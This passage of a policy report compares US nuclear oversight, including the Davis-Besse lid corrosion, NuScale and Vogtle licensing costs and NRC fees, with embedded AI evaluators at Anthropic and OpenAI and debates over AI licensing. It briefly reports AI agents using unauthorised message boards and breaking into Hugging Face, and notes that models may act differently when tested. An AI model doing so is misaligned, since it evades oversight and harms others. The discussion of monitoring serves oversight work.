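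| Colour | Added core damage frequency per year | Safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10^-6 (one in a million) | Very low |
| White | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | Substantial |
| Red | Above 10^-4 (one in 10,000) | High |

The calculation also accounts for how long the fault lasted. Suppose a backup pump has a defect that would add 2×10^-5 a year if nobody fixed it, and inspectors find that the defect has been present for 60 days. It added 2×10^-5 × 60/365, or about 3.3×10^-6, which is white. The same defect would have been yellow if it had lasted more than six months.

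The colours determine a reactor's place in the action matrix, a table with five columns. A reactor with nothing worse than green is in Column 1 and gets only baseline inspections. One or two white results usually move it to Column 2, and a yellow one to Column 3. According to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024), the NRC's regional office handles the extra scrutiny in Columns 2 and 3, and headquarters also gets involved in Columns 4 and 5. A plant in Column 5 is not allowed to run.

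Because the NRC fixes these responses in advance, its officials have less room to go easy on an owner they trust. Small findings can also add up. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, spent more than three years in Column 4 because of three white findings, with no yellow or red ones. When some people wanted only yellow and red findings to move a plant to a different column, Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) printed the counterargument that small findings can give early warning of larger problems.

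### What a resident inspector does

The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at plants in the late 1970s. Most sites have two, and some larger ones have more. NRC rules require the owner to give them an office and the same immediate access to the plant as a regular employee, and forbid anyone to warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. Resident inspectors visit the control room, watch tests, sit in on meetings and read the plant's own fault reports. A plant typically produces several hundred of these reports a month, so inspectors can follow up on only some of them.

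Residents usually live near the plant, so they may come to know its staff as neighbours. To limit such ties, the NRC moves them after seven years at most and forbids them to own shares in the company. But an inspector takes years to learn what is normal at a particular plant, and after a transfer the replacement has to start from scratch.

A resident inspector cannot order the operators to do anything. If something looks unsafe, the inspector tells the shift manager and then the regional office, and only senior NRC officials can order a shutdown. This keeps responsibility for running the reactor with the people licensed to run it, but an inspector who is worried has to persuade someone else at the company or the agency before anything is done.

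### The acid on the lid

The cooling water at Davis-Besse contained boric acid, which helps control the chain reaction. The reactor vessel, the steel pot around the fuel, had a lid more than six inches thick, with 69 tubes called nozzles passing through it. When a nozzle cracks, water seeps out. Usually the water flashes to steam and leaves harmless dry crystals. If some of the water stays liquid, the acid becomes more concentrated as the water evaporates and can dissolve carbon steel at up to four inches a year.

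Engineers had known about that rate since the late 1980s, after two other plants found corrosion on their lids. France required such thorough inspections of cracked nozzles that owners found it cheaper to replace the lids. The NRC also knew about the cracks but thought they grew too slowly to be urgent.

Congress asked its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), why the NRC had missed the damage. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes several signs that had reached the inspectors. Until 1998, the plant's unexplained loss of cooling water was at most about 0.06 gallons a minute. It then rose to as much as 0.8, mainly because of a faulty relief valve. After the company repaired the valve in 1999, the loss stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, several times its old level. Nobody at the NRC pursued the increase because the loss was below the agency's limit of one gallon a minute.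 The company later estimated that the nozzle next to the hole was leaking only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

Boric acid was also settling all over the containment building. Workers had seldom needed to clean the air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, and some contained particles of rust. In 1999, inspectors called this a "distraction to plant personnel".

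The plainest evidence was a set of photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid, which a company official said he showed to one of the two residents during a refuelling shutdown in 2000. The resident did not remember them, but said he would not have thought them significant. The other resident said that if he had read the report, he would have assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting. The company recorded that workers had cleaned it, but much of the acid was still there.

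### The shutdown order of 2001

In the spring of 2001, inspections at Oconee, in South Carolina, found cracks running around several nozzles. These were worse than cracks along the length of a nozzle, because they could let the whole tube shoot out of the lid. That August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its next refuelling shutdown, at the end of March 2002.

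NRC staff had good reason to refuse. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked and leaking nozzles, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. Any leak through that part of the reactor would have violated the licence. But the agency decided it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on that ground, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the reactor down.

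Staff instead drafted an order on the grounds that a hazard might exist. They had no written guidance for such a decision, so they used the guidance for licence changes, which set out five safety principles. In September they concluded that the plant met only one of the five, and they later doubted that it met even that one.

At the end of November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the commissioners, and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary. The next day the company offered to shut the reactor down on 16 February, run it seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler until then, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. The NRC accepted within days and never issued the order. One NRC official dismissed the measures as "window dressing". The agency later learned that the assigned operator would also be doing his normal job.

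The NRC had also estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and open a hole, and it used FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that such a hole would lead to core damage. Multiplying these gave a core damage risk of 5.4×10^-5 a year. Under the guidance it was using, the NRC would not normally allow a change that added more than 10^-5. The NRC put the added risk for the seven extra weeks alone at about 1 in 200,000, and officials argued that this was acceptable because it was temporary.

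GAO's three consultants, including Thomas Pigford, a former member of the Kemeny Commission, thought the estimate was too low, mainly because it left out corrosion. They also thought a realistic margin of error would have been wide enough to make the number nearly useless. The NRC later put the added chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown at about 6×10^-3, or 1 in 170, which supports their view.

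The NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation. The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had made the decision largely to save the company money. The NRC denied this. GAO found nothing in the files to settle the question, and such poor records are a serious failing in a regulator.

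### The discovery and the two-year outage

Davis-Besse shut down on schedule in February. Workers found three cracked nozzles and began to repair them. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says that in early March they found a hole in the vessel head by chance. It covered 20 to 30 square inches and went all the way through the carbon steel. Only a stainless steel lining, three-sixteenths of an inch thick, had been holding back water at more than 2,000 pounds per square inch. The lining was meant to resist corrosion, and it had already bulged and begun to crack.

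If the reactor's lid had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water quickly, and its safety would have depended on the emergency systems. The NRC estimated in 2004 that the lid could have lasted 2 to 13 months beyond mid-February 2002. FirstEnergy had originally planned to keep the reactor running until about two weeks before the earliest estimated failure date.

The reactor stayed shut for two years while FirstEnergy replaced the lid and the plant's managers, and the outage cost about $640 million. In 2005 the NRC proposed a fine of $5.45 million, its largest ever, mostly for running the reactor with the leak and letting it damage the lid, with a small part for giving the agency inaccurate information. The following year the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, and accepted that the government could prove employees had knowingly misled the NRC. The NRC's fine was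 less than 1% of the cost of the outage, so the outage gave other owners a far stronger reason to look after their lids.

### Why the people on site missed it

The resident inspectors had most of the evidence but did not know what it meant, because nobody had trained them to connect rust in an air filter with a hole in the reactor's lid. The regional inspector who oversaw the refuelling in 2000 had never heard of the NRC's notices on boric acid, and his branch chief did not know about the clogged filters. The Inspector General blamed poor communication inside the agency, since specialists who might have recognised the pattern never heard about the evidence.

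Davis-Besse got less scrutiny because the NRC considered its operator, FirstEnergy, a good performer and focused on more troubled plants in the region. The NRC had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse for most of a year starting in June 1997, and again from September 1999 to May 2000. Nationwide, inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001.

From 2000, the Reactor Oversight Process allowed inspectors to include only issues of more than minor significance in their reports. The leak was within the limit, so it disappeared from the reports just as it was becoming dangerous. The NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting how plants controlled boric acid, because inspectors had rarely had time to use it. In 1999 it had closed the office it set up after Three Mile Island to study operating events.

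According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, an internal team made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two. The agency ordered more thorough examinations of reactor lids and trained its inspectors to recognise acid damage. GAO thought this would prevent another corroded lid but not other kinds of unexpected problems. It wanted the NRC to look for early signs that a company was putting production ahead of safety, as FirstEnergy had when it limited acid removal to fit the restart schedule. The NRC replied that this would amount to managing the plant. In 2006, however, it added safety culture to its oversight, meaning the priority an organisation actually gives to safety. It followed FirstEnergy's progress until 2009.

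GAO doubted that inspectors would have followed up the signs even with every post filled. This matters now because the government wants inspection to take less effort. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress asked the NRC for ways to make inspection more efficient. President Trump's order of May 2025 went further, giving the agency 18 months to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce "unnecessary burdens." The two obvious places to save are baseline inspection hours and the second resident at sites with one reactor. Cutting the hours inspectors spend checking routine paperwork would probably do little harm. Removing the second resident is riskier, because that person may be the only colleague on site who can question what the first has come to regard as normal.

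### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers began a voluntary version of the resident system in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access like an employee's. The team has six people, and Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stressed in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports.

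Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

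The argument for placing evaluators inside AI companies is much the same as the one for resident inspectors at reactors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders used to test only the finished model, shortly before release. Such a test could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

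| | NRC residents | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The whole plant, unannounced | Like an employee's | An agreed scope; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Who pays | The NRC, mostly from fees on licensees | METR is a nonprofit; Anthropic provides equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing |
| Publication | The NRC publishes inspection reports | METR publishes, with no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce may publish nothing on internal-only models |
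| Redaction | The NRC decides | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Rotation or length of stay | Seven years at most | Team in place since October 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Power to stop work | None, but the NRC can order a shutdown | None | None |

METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to a resident's, and its first results appeared on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold the company had set as an early warning. It is a good sign that METR could publish this disagreement. Weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's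 Risk Report* (2026) under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes that did not alter the conclusions.

The redactions are more troubling. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could list the kinds of evidence missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust but cannot check the conclusions. The NRC also keeps trade secrets out of its reports, but the regulator decides what qualifies.

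At OpenAI the main difficulty is scope. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained in early December that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but is clearly right that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. A narrow scope can miss problems like the one at Davis-Besse, where the clues were in air coolers and filters that nobody would have included in an agreed study of the reactor's lid.

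Under another of OpenAI's conditions, Apollo may not publish anything it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. An NRC resident inspector who hears from a mechanic that the reactor lid is still dirty can report this without asking the utility. Transluce's full, unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is useful, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review, and no government official is guaranteed to see the findings.

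Reactor owners also pay for most of their own regulation, so funding need not be the decisive difference between nuclear inspection and AI evaluation. But reactor owners cannot choose a different regulator, while an AI developer can decide which evaluators to invite back. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund this work and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years, so Accenture could put a large investment at risk by displeasing Anthropic.

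No one is required to act when an AI evaluator reports a problem. When a reactor gets a yellow finding, it moves to another column of the NRC's Action Matrix, and the NRC must inspect it more closely. METR's opinion that Anthropic may have crossed its own threshold had no such consequence, because no agency had licensed the company. Government evaluators under the draft SAFE AI Act would at least work for a body with power to act.

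### Inspecting without core damage frequency

Core damage frequency lets the NRC compare a faulty pump with a badly trained operator, because it expresses both as a change in the chance of core damage. AI has no equivalent measure. Engineers agree on what a damaged core is, whereas an AI catastrophe could be an epidemic, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Reactor analysts also have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, while AI developers replace their models within months, so records of how a model fails go out of date. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is not a concern with a valve.

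Even for reactors, risk estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. The NRC's estimate for Davis-Besse was far too low because its analysts had left out the corrosion already under way in the reactor vessel head. An AI regulator that came up with a similar figure today would risk omitting much more.

The NRC grades some findings without using core damage frequency, however. For security and emergency planning, it has written rules about which requirement a plant failed to meet and how badly. An inspector at an AI company could work the same way. The company should be able to list every model running internally, and the inspector could check whether its monitoring system covers all of them. The inspector could also insert records of known misbehaviour into the logs, then measure how many the monitors catch and how long it takes before a person reads the alert. METR has already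 stress-tested OpenAI's monitors and plans another assessment.

Inspectors can also check whether promised repairs were made. In 1999, after acid had corroded bolts on a valve at Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy promised to improve its corrosion programme. NRC inspectors approved the plan but never went back to see whether the company had finished the work. An inspector at an AI developer could ask engineers to demonstrate each fix that the company promised after its last incident.

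These checks should happen on a regular schedule and cover the whole company, as the NRC's quarterly grades cover a whole plant. Inspectors would then see models that a developer never intends to sell. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed companies rather than single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals rather than at each release.

Regular visits would also let inspectors compare a company's current record with its past one. The leak at Davis-Besse never reached the NRC's limit, but for more than two years it was at least double its earlier level. At OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May 2026, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. An inspector who counted such incidents every month might have noticed the change in time if someone had explained what it could lead to, which nobody did for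 the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse.

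## NuScale and Vogtle: the cost of a reactor licence

A company that designs a new reactor has to pay for approval long before it has anything to sell, whereas a reactor's owner pays for annual inspections once the plant is earning money. Opponents of AI licensing argue that a similar upfront expense would keep new developers out and protect the companies already at the frontier. Most of the recent evidence on what nuclear approval costs comes from two American projects: NuScale's small reactor, which the NRC certified, and units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which are now running.

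### NuScale's half a billion dollars

NuScale Power, an Oregon company, designed a plant with up to 12 small, factory-built reactor modules. Water circulates through the core by natural convection, without pumps. The company began discussing the design with the NRC in 2008 and finished its application in December 2016. The application ran to more than 12,000 pages, with 14 technical reports and over 2 million pages of supporting material for the NRC's auditors. The agency accepted it in March 2017 and completed the safety review 41 months later, in August 2020. Because a certification is a regulation, the commissioners still had to adopt it. The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) took effect in February 2023.

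NuScale Power said it had spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of labour. Most of that money did not go to the regulator, although people often quote the sum as the price of a reactor licence. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) reported that the company expected to pay $67 million to $77 million in NRC fees, including $12 million for the years before it applied. Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts* (2021) later put the fees at around $70 million, or about a seventh of the total.

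The rest paid for engineering, tests and documents, much of which NuScale would have needed anyway to build a plant. *Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews*, by the NRC's Bradford (2015), made the same point about an $800 million figure then circulating for another design. No public account separates the work NuScale did for its own purposes from the work it did only to satisfy the NRC. The licence therefore cost more than $70 million and probably a good deal less than $500 million.

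Taxpayers also paid part of the cost. According to the Department of Energy's *NRC Approves First U.S. Small Modular Reactor Design*, the department had spent more than $400 million on small reactors since 2014. Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra (2021), in *Unlocking Advanced Nuclear Innovation*, say that a significant part of NuScale's federal money went to fees and engineering connected with the review.

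### Who made the review expensive

Bergman (2021), NuScale's head of regulatory affairs, complained in a letter, *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review of the NuScale Power, LLC*, that NRC staff wanted more detail than earlier applicants had supplied, for example on the radiation shielding where pipes pass through a wall. They also made the company analyse accidents much rarer than one in a million per reactor-year. NuScale often gave in because it had no neutral official to appeal to and every argument took time. Bergman thought this made the burden grow from one applicant to the next.

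In the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), the agency's staff admitted some of this. They had met their 42-month schedule but never given NuScale an estimate of the total cost, and they could not show that they had spent the most hours on the most dangerous parts of the design. But they also found that NuScale had applied before its design was ready. The company had not finished the required piping design, and after tests during the review it had to change a valve system for emergency cooling, so the staff had to review the new version.

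Some of the changes dealt with real hazards. In some accidents, for example, the boron in the cooling water could have spread unevenly, and the chain reaction might have restarted. The money NuScale spent on problems like this made the reactor safer, though the extra detail on wall shielding may well have done very little for safety.

Fees have risen. In 2017 dollars, the NRC charged $24 million and $32 million to certify two designs submitted in the late 1980s. For three large designs submitted between 2005 and 2007, the charges had reached $78 million to $95 million by 2015, and only one of those reviews had finished. The comparison comes from the Nuclear Energy Institute, which lobbies for reactor companies, but it uses the NRC's figures. NuScale's plant has about a third as many safety systems as a large reactor, yet its review took more than 250,000 staff hours. That is near the top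 of the range of 108,000 to 257,104 hours in the NRC's *New Reactors Business Line Fee Estimates* (2025).

### A certified design that nobody ordered

The certificate covered modules of 50 megawatts. By the time it took effect, NuScale wanted to sell a 77-megawatt version, which needed a new approval. The NRC accepted the application for it in July 2023 and approved the design in May 2025, two months ahead of its schedule and, according to the NRC (2025), under budget. The agency already knew much of the design from the first review. The new approval is weaker than the certificate because it binds the NRC's staff but not its commissioners or licensing boards.

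By then NuScale's first customer, a group of local utilities called Utah Associated Municipal Power Systems (UAMPS), had given up its plan to build six of the larger modules in Idaho. IEEFA's *Eye-popping new cost estimates released for NuScale small modular reactor* put the cost at about $9.3 billion, or $20,139 per kilowatt, roughly the same per kilowatt as Vogtle. UAMPS pointed to higher interest rates and to two-year price rises of 54% for steel plate and 106% for carbon steel piping. Utility Dive reported that the project needed buyers for 80% of its output by February 2024. The partners cancelled it in November 2023 because they did not expect to find enough buyers.

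According to UAMPS's *Carbon Free Power Project*, the application for a licence to build and run the plant was on track for January 2024, so the project failed before the NRC could refuse it. The years of design review may still have hurt the project somewhat by pushing construction into a period of high prices, but a faster review would not have lowered the price of steel. When the second approval came, Utility Dive noted that NuScale was still looking for its first American customer.

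### Oklo's denial and some quicker permits

Oklo, a Californian start-up, applied in March 2020 to build a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho. According to the National Academies, the NRC denied the application in January 2022 because the company had not responded adequately to requests for information. Oklo could apply again, and it still listed on the New York Stock Exchange in 2024. Sam Altman chaired Oklo throughout this period, and 16 months after the denial he asked Congress to license AI developers.

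Recent reviews have been faster. Kairos Power applied in autumn 2021 to build a small test reactor in Tennessee and had a construction permit by December 2023. The review of its next application, for a two-reactor plant on the same site, took about 16 months. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled power reactor in Wyoming and got its construction permit two years later. These reviews were narrower than NuScale's, because the NRC doesn't review the final design until a company applies for an operating licence. An executive order now requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months.

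### Vogtle: $14 billion becomes $35 billion

Georgia Power and its partners applied for a combined licence for Vogtle 3 and 4 in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. They expected to spend about $14 billion and start the reactors in 2016 and 2017. Unit 3 began commercial operation in July 2023 and unit 4 in April 2024, at a total cost of about $35 billion, including interest.

No official account divides the extra $21 billion among its causes, but a lawsuit gives a rough figure for licensing. In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers to show that new reactors could withstand the impact of a large airliner. Westinghouse, which designed Vogtle's reactors, strengthened the building around them, but the NRC rejected its first attempt. In 2012 Westinghouse and its construction partner demanded roughly $900 million from the owners for the late approval of the design and the licence. Contractors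 who sue have an incentive to claim at least their full costs, yet this claim equals only about 4% of the overrun. It excludes the costs that the NRC's rules added during construction, for which nobody has a good estimate.

Design changes during construction are harder to separate from licensing. The National Academies attribute part of Vogtle's delay to significant design changes that became apparent only after construction had started. In 2012, for example, workers laid the steel reinforcing bars for unit 3's foundation in a way that differed from the certified design. The owners had to get their licence amended and did not pour the concrete until March 2013. Builders of an ordinary power station would have asked an engineer whether the bars were strong enough and carried on. But the contractor had failed to follow the approved drawings, so licensing and the contractor's error each caused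 part of the delay.

Contractors caused much of the rest. A factory in Louisiana delivered large sections of the plant late and with defects, Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and workers later had to redo electrical cabling in unit 3. In a 2023 report on advanced nuclear power, the Department of Energy blamed Vogtle's costs on an incomplete design, inexperienced suppliers and a shortage of trained workers. The owners of two reactors of the same model in South Carolina abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. China's first four were also years late, and the NRC did not regulate them. An unfinished new design can explain those delays.

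### What the cost studies can say about regulation

In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide, by country and by the year construction began. They used "overnight" cost, which excludes interest during construction. The median cost of American reactors finished after Three Mile Island was nearly three times that of reactors finished before it, but South Korean costs fell by about half between the early 1970s and 2008. Lovering and her colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

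Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler objected in 2017 that leaving out interest hides much of what a delay costs, and that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures. Both criticisms matter here, the first because a slow regulator costs a builder money mainly through delay. The study can show that something went wrong in the United States that did not go wrong everywhere, but not that the NRC was the cause, since South Korea also differed in having a single state-owned utility that kept building similar reactors with experienced crews.

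In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated how much each component of the cost of American reactors had contributed to the total increase. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the rise came from "soft" costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers, rather than from equipment. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. At recent plants, workers got as little as a thirteenth as much done per hour as the industry had expected.

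Soft costs do not show how much of the increase regulation caused. They include the time an engineer spends on quality records, whether the NRC required those records or the company had to replace lost ones. The study therefore shows that thicker concrete and extra pumps do not explain most of the increase, but not how much of the paperwork was necessary.

The fees are small compared with the cost of a plant, since $70 million is only 0.5% of Vogtle's original budget. If regulation made American reactors unaffordable, it did so mainly through rules on how to build them. AI licensing could likewise combine a modest application fee with an expensive condition, such as protecting a model's weights from foreign spies.

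### The moat objection

A moat, in business slang, is anything that protects an established company from competitors. The moat objection is that licensing protects incumbents in two ways. Approval costs roughly the same for any applicant, so it is a bigger burden for a small entrant than for a large incumbent. Incumbents also help to write the rules, so they can favour requirements they already meet.

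The arithmetic of the cost is simple. Suppose that an AI licence costs $50 million in fees, testing and documents, whatever the size of the applicant. (The budgets here are invented.)

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $20 billion | $250 million |
| One licence for the company | 0.25% of the budget | 20% |
| A licence for each of three models a year | 0.75% | 60% |

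Waiting for the review widens the gap between the small and large developers. If the review takes six months and the small developer has nothing else to sell, it must find another $125 million to pay its staff and rent its computers. The large developer loses some sales but still earns money from its older models. Kairos was in the small developer's position in 2021. One of its vice-presidents told a webinar that year that it had already paid $2 million in NRC fees, before the formal review had begun, for a demonstration reactor that would never earn revenue.

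Oklo's application illustrates how incumbents can influence the rules. Southern Company, the large utility that owns Georgia Power, led an industry project to write guidance on safety analysis for new types of reactor, with money from the Department of Energy. The NRC endorsed the guidance in 2020, and it became the normal way to apply. Oklo, a start-up, thought the method was needlessly complicated for a reactor as small as its own and used a simpler analysis. The NRC said it was willing to consider this, and denied the application over missing information rather than the choice of method. The National Academies found a similar division over reform: owners of existing reactors mostly want the rules to stay stable, while some designers of new ones want big changes.

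Many people have made this objection to AI licensing. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen accused AI executives of seeking a cartel that the government would protect from start-ups and open-source software. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng said large companies were using fear of human extinction to promote burdensome licensing, which he called a bad idea, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying to capture their regulators. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said much the same about Anthropic in 2025. Andreessen and LeCun had interests of their own, since Andreessen invests in start-ups and Meta was giving its models away, but academics such as Neel Guha and his colleagues share the worry.

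The history of the proposals only partly supports the objection. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but by 2025 he opposed requiring approval before release, and Anthropic's draft bill would not require licences. If licences protected established companies so well from competition, those companies should have kept asking for them, though they may have concluded that having no regulation would suit them better.

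### Exempting small developers

The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act does for those that spend less than $1 billion on AI over three years. This removes the burden from university groups and most start-ups, and it is easy to administer.

It works less well for a company that is growing. A developer that has just crossed the FRONTIER Act's threshold spends an average of about $330 million a year, so the hypothetical $50 million licence would take 15% of its budget, against 0.25% for the largest developer. Companies in this position are the most likely to challenge the incumbents. Some might stop growing just below the threshold, or sell to a company that already has a licence. Congress could ease the burden by phasing duties in over a couple of years, but new entrants would then run frontier models under weaker controls than their rivals.

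An exemption based on spending also assumes that small developers make harmless models, which becomes less reliable as the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls. Legislators could lower the spending threshold to cover more of these models, but that would bring back licensing costs for the small developers the exemption was meant to spare.

### Training costs that already keep entrants out

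Supporters of licensing also answer that few companies could afford to compete anyway. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, estimated that training one of the most capable models cost over $100 million and would cost $1 billion by 2027. It gave the small number of such models as one reason approval could work. A $50 million licence would add only 5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run.

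This is a good answer for the leading developers, but it treats the training run as the whole cost of entry. Investors also care about timing and risk, and they would have to invest the billion dollars before learning whether anyone could use the model. Reactor developers face the same risk. The National Academies warn that the NRC might reject a feature, or add costly requirements, after an applicant has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. An incumbent with revenue from other models can survive a refusal that would put a newcomer out of business. *Certified Safe* itself lists the burden of regulation on American innovation among the plan's five main challenges.

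### Sharing the evidence

The cost per applicant would fall if developers could reuse each other's safety evidence. Reactor design certification already works this way. The NRC reviews a design once, and every later buyer can cite the result. UAMPS hoped that even its abandoned licence application would serve as a model for other projects. An AI regulator could publish standard tests, run them on its own computers, and let every company that uses a common safeguard cite the same study of it.

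Unlike reactors built to one certified design, however, AI models are not meant to be identical. A test showing that one company's model refuses to help with a biological weapon reveals little about another company's model, or even the next version of the same one. Companies would also hesitate to give competitors their best evidence. Shared evidence would therefore help most with things developers have in common, such as data-centre security and incident reporting.

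Gilbert and colleagues argue that the first companies to bring new reactor designs to the NRC pay for it to learn about them, and that later applicants benefit. In nuclear power these pioneers were often small companies like NuScale. In AI they would almost certainly be the largest developers, since they would be the first to need a licence. A newcomer could then use the forms, tests and precedents already in place, which would weaken the incumbents' advantage. But if Bergman is right that demands grow with each applicant, the newcomer would face more of them than the incumbents did. NuScale's quick second review does not settle which effect is stronger, because the company was returning with a design that the NRC had largely seen before.

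Waiving every fee would have saved NuScale about a seventh of the half a billion dollars it spent, so public funding would help only modestly. Gilbert and colleagues want Congress to cut or abolish fees for new applicants, and point out that the Federal Aviation Administration charges none for licensing. Even some small companies want to keep a charge. According to Reuters Events, Oklo's co-founder Caroline Cochran said at a 2021 webinar that applicants should have "skin in the game", so that nobody wastes the NRC's time to get publicity.

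### Delay when models change within months

None of these replies addresses how long a review takes. A review as long as NuScale's that began in July 2023, four months after GPT-4's release, would end in December 2026. Even the review of the second NuScale design, which finished early, lasted 22 months. Changes like those NuScale made halfway through would be routine for an AI developer, which keeps training and adjusting a model until the day it is released, and each change could force reviewers to redo work.

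AI might speed up reviews as well. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents for the applicant and the NRC exchange technical questions and answers, while people make the important safety decisions. It estimates that this would cut a 42-month, $89 million reactor review to 15 months and between $21 million and $44 million. These figures are projections from a pilot system, not results from an actual licensing case, and a 15-month review would still be far too long for an AI model.

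Delay can also hurt incumbents. If only the most capable models needed approval, the leading developers would have to wait while their competitors caught up. In June 2026 the government held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Delay hurts a newcomer most when its first product is a frontier model and it has no licence. If the licence covered the company rather than each model, the newcomer would wait only once. It could also apply while still raising money and building its data centre, as a utility applies before pouring concrete for a reactor.

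## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 2024: fees, staff and independence

Since 1990, Congress has required the NRC to collect most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates, such as the $70 million that NuScale paid. The fees give the NRC a large income at relatively little cost to taxpayers, but they have given it little protection from the White House. In 2025 and 2026, the NRC lost a commissioner, more than a tenth of its staff and the freedom to issue rules without White House review.

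### How reactor owners pay for the NRC

A 1952 law lets federal agencies charge for services that benefit a particular person or company. In 1990 Congress, trying to reduce the deficit, required the NRC to recover nearly all of its budget from licensees and applicants. Under the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019, the NRC now subtracts the cost of certain activities that taxpayers fund, such as preparing rules for advanced reactors, and recovers about 100% of the rest. The Act also limits a reactor's annual fee to its 2015 level plus inflation and requires the NRC to set schedules for its reviews.

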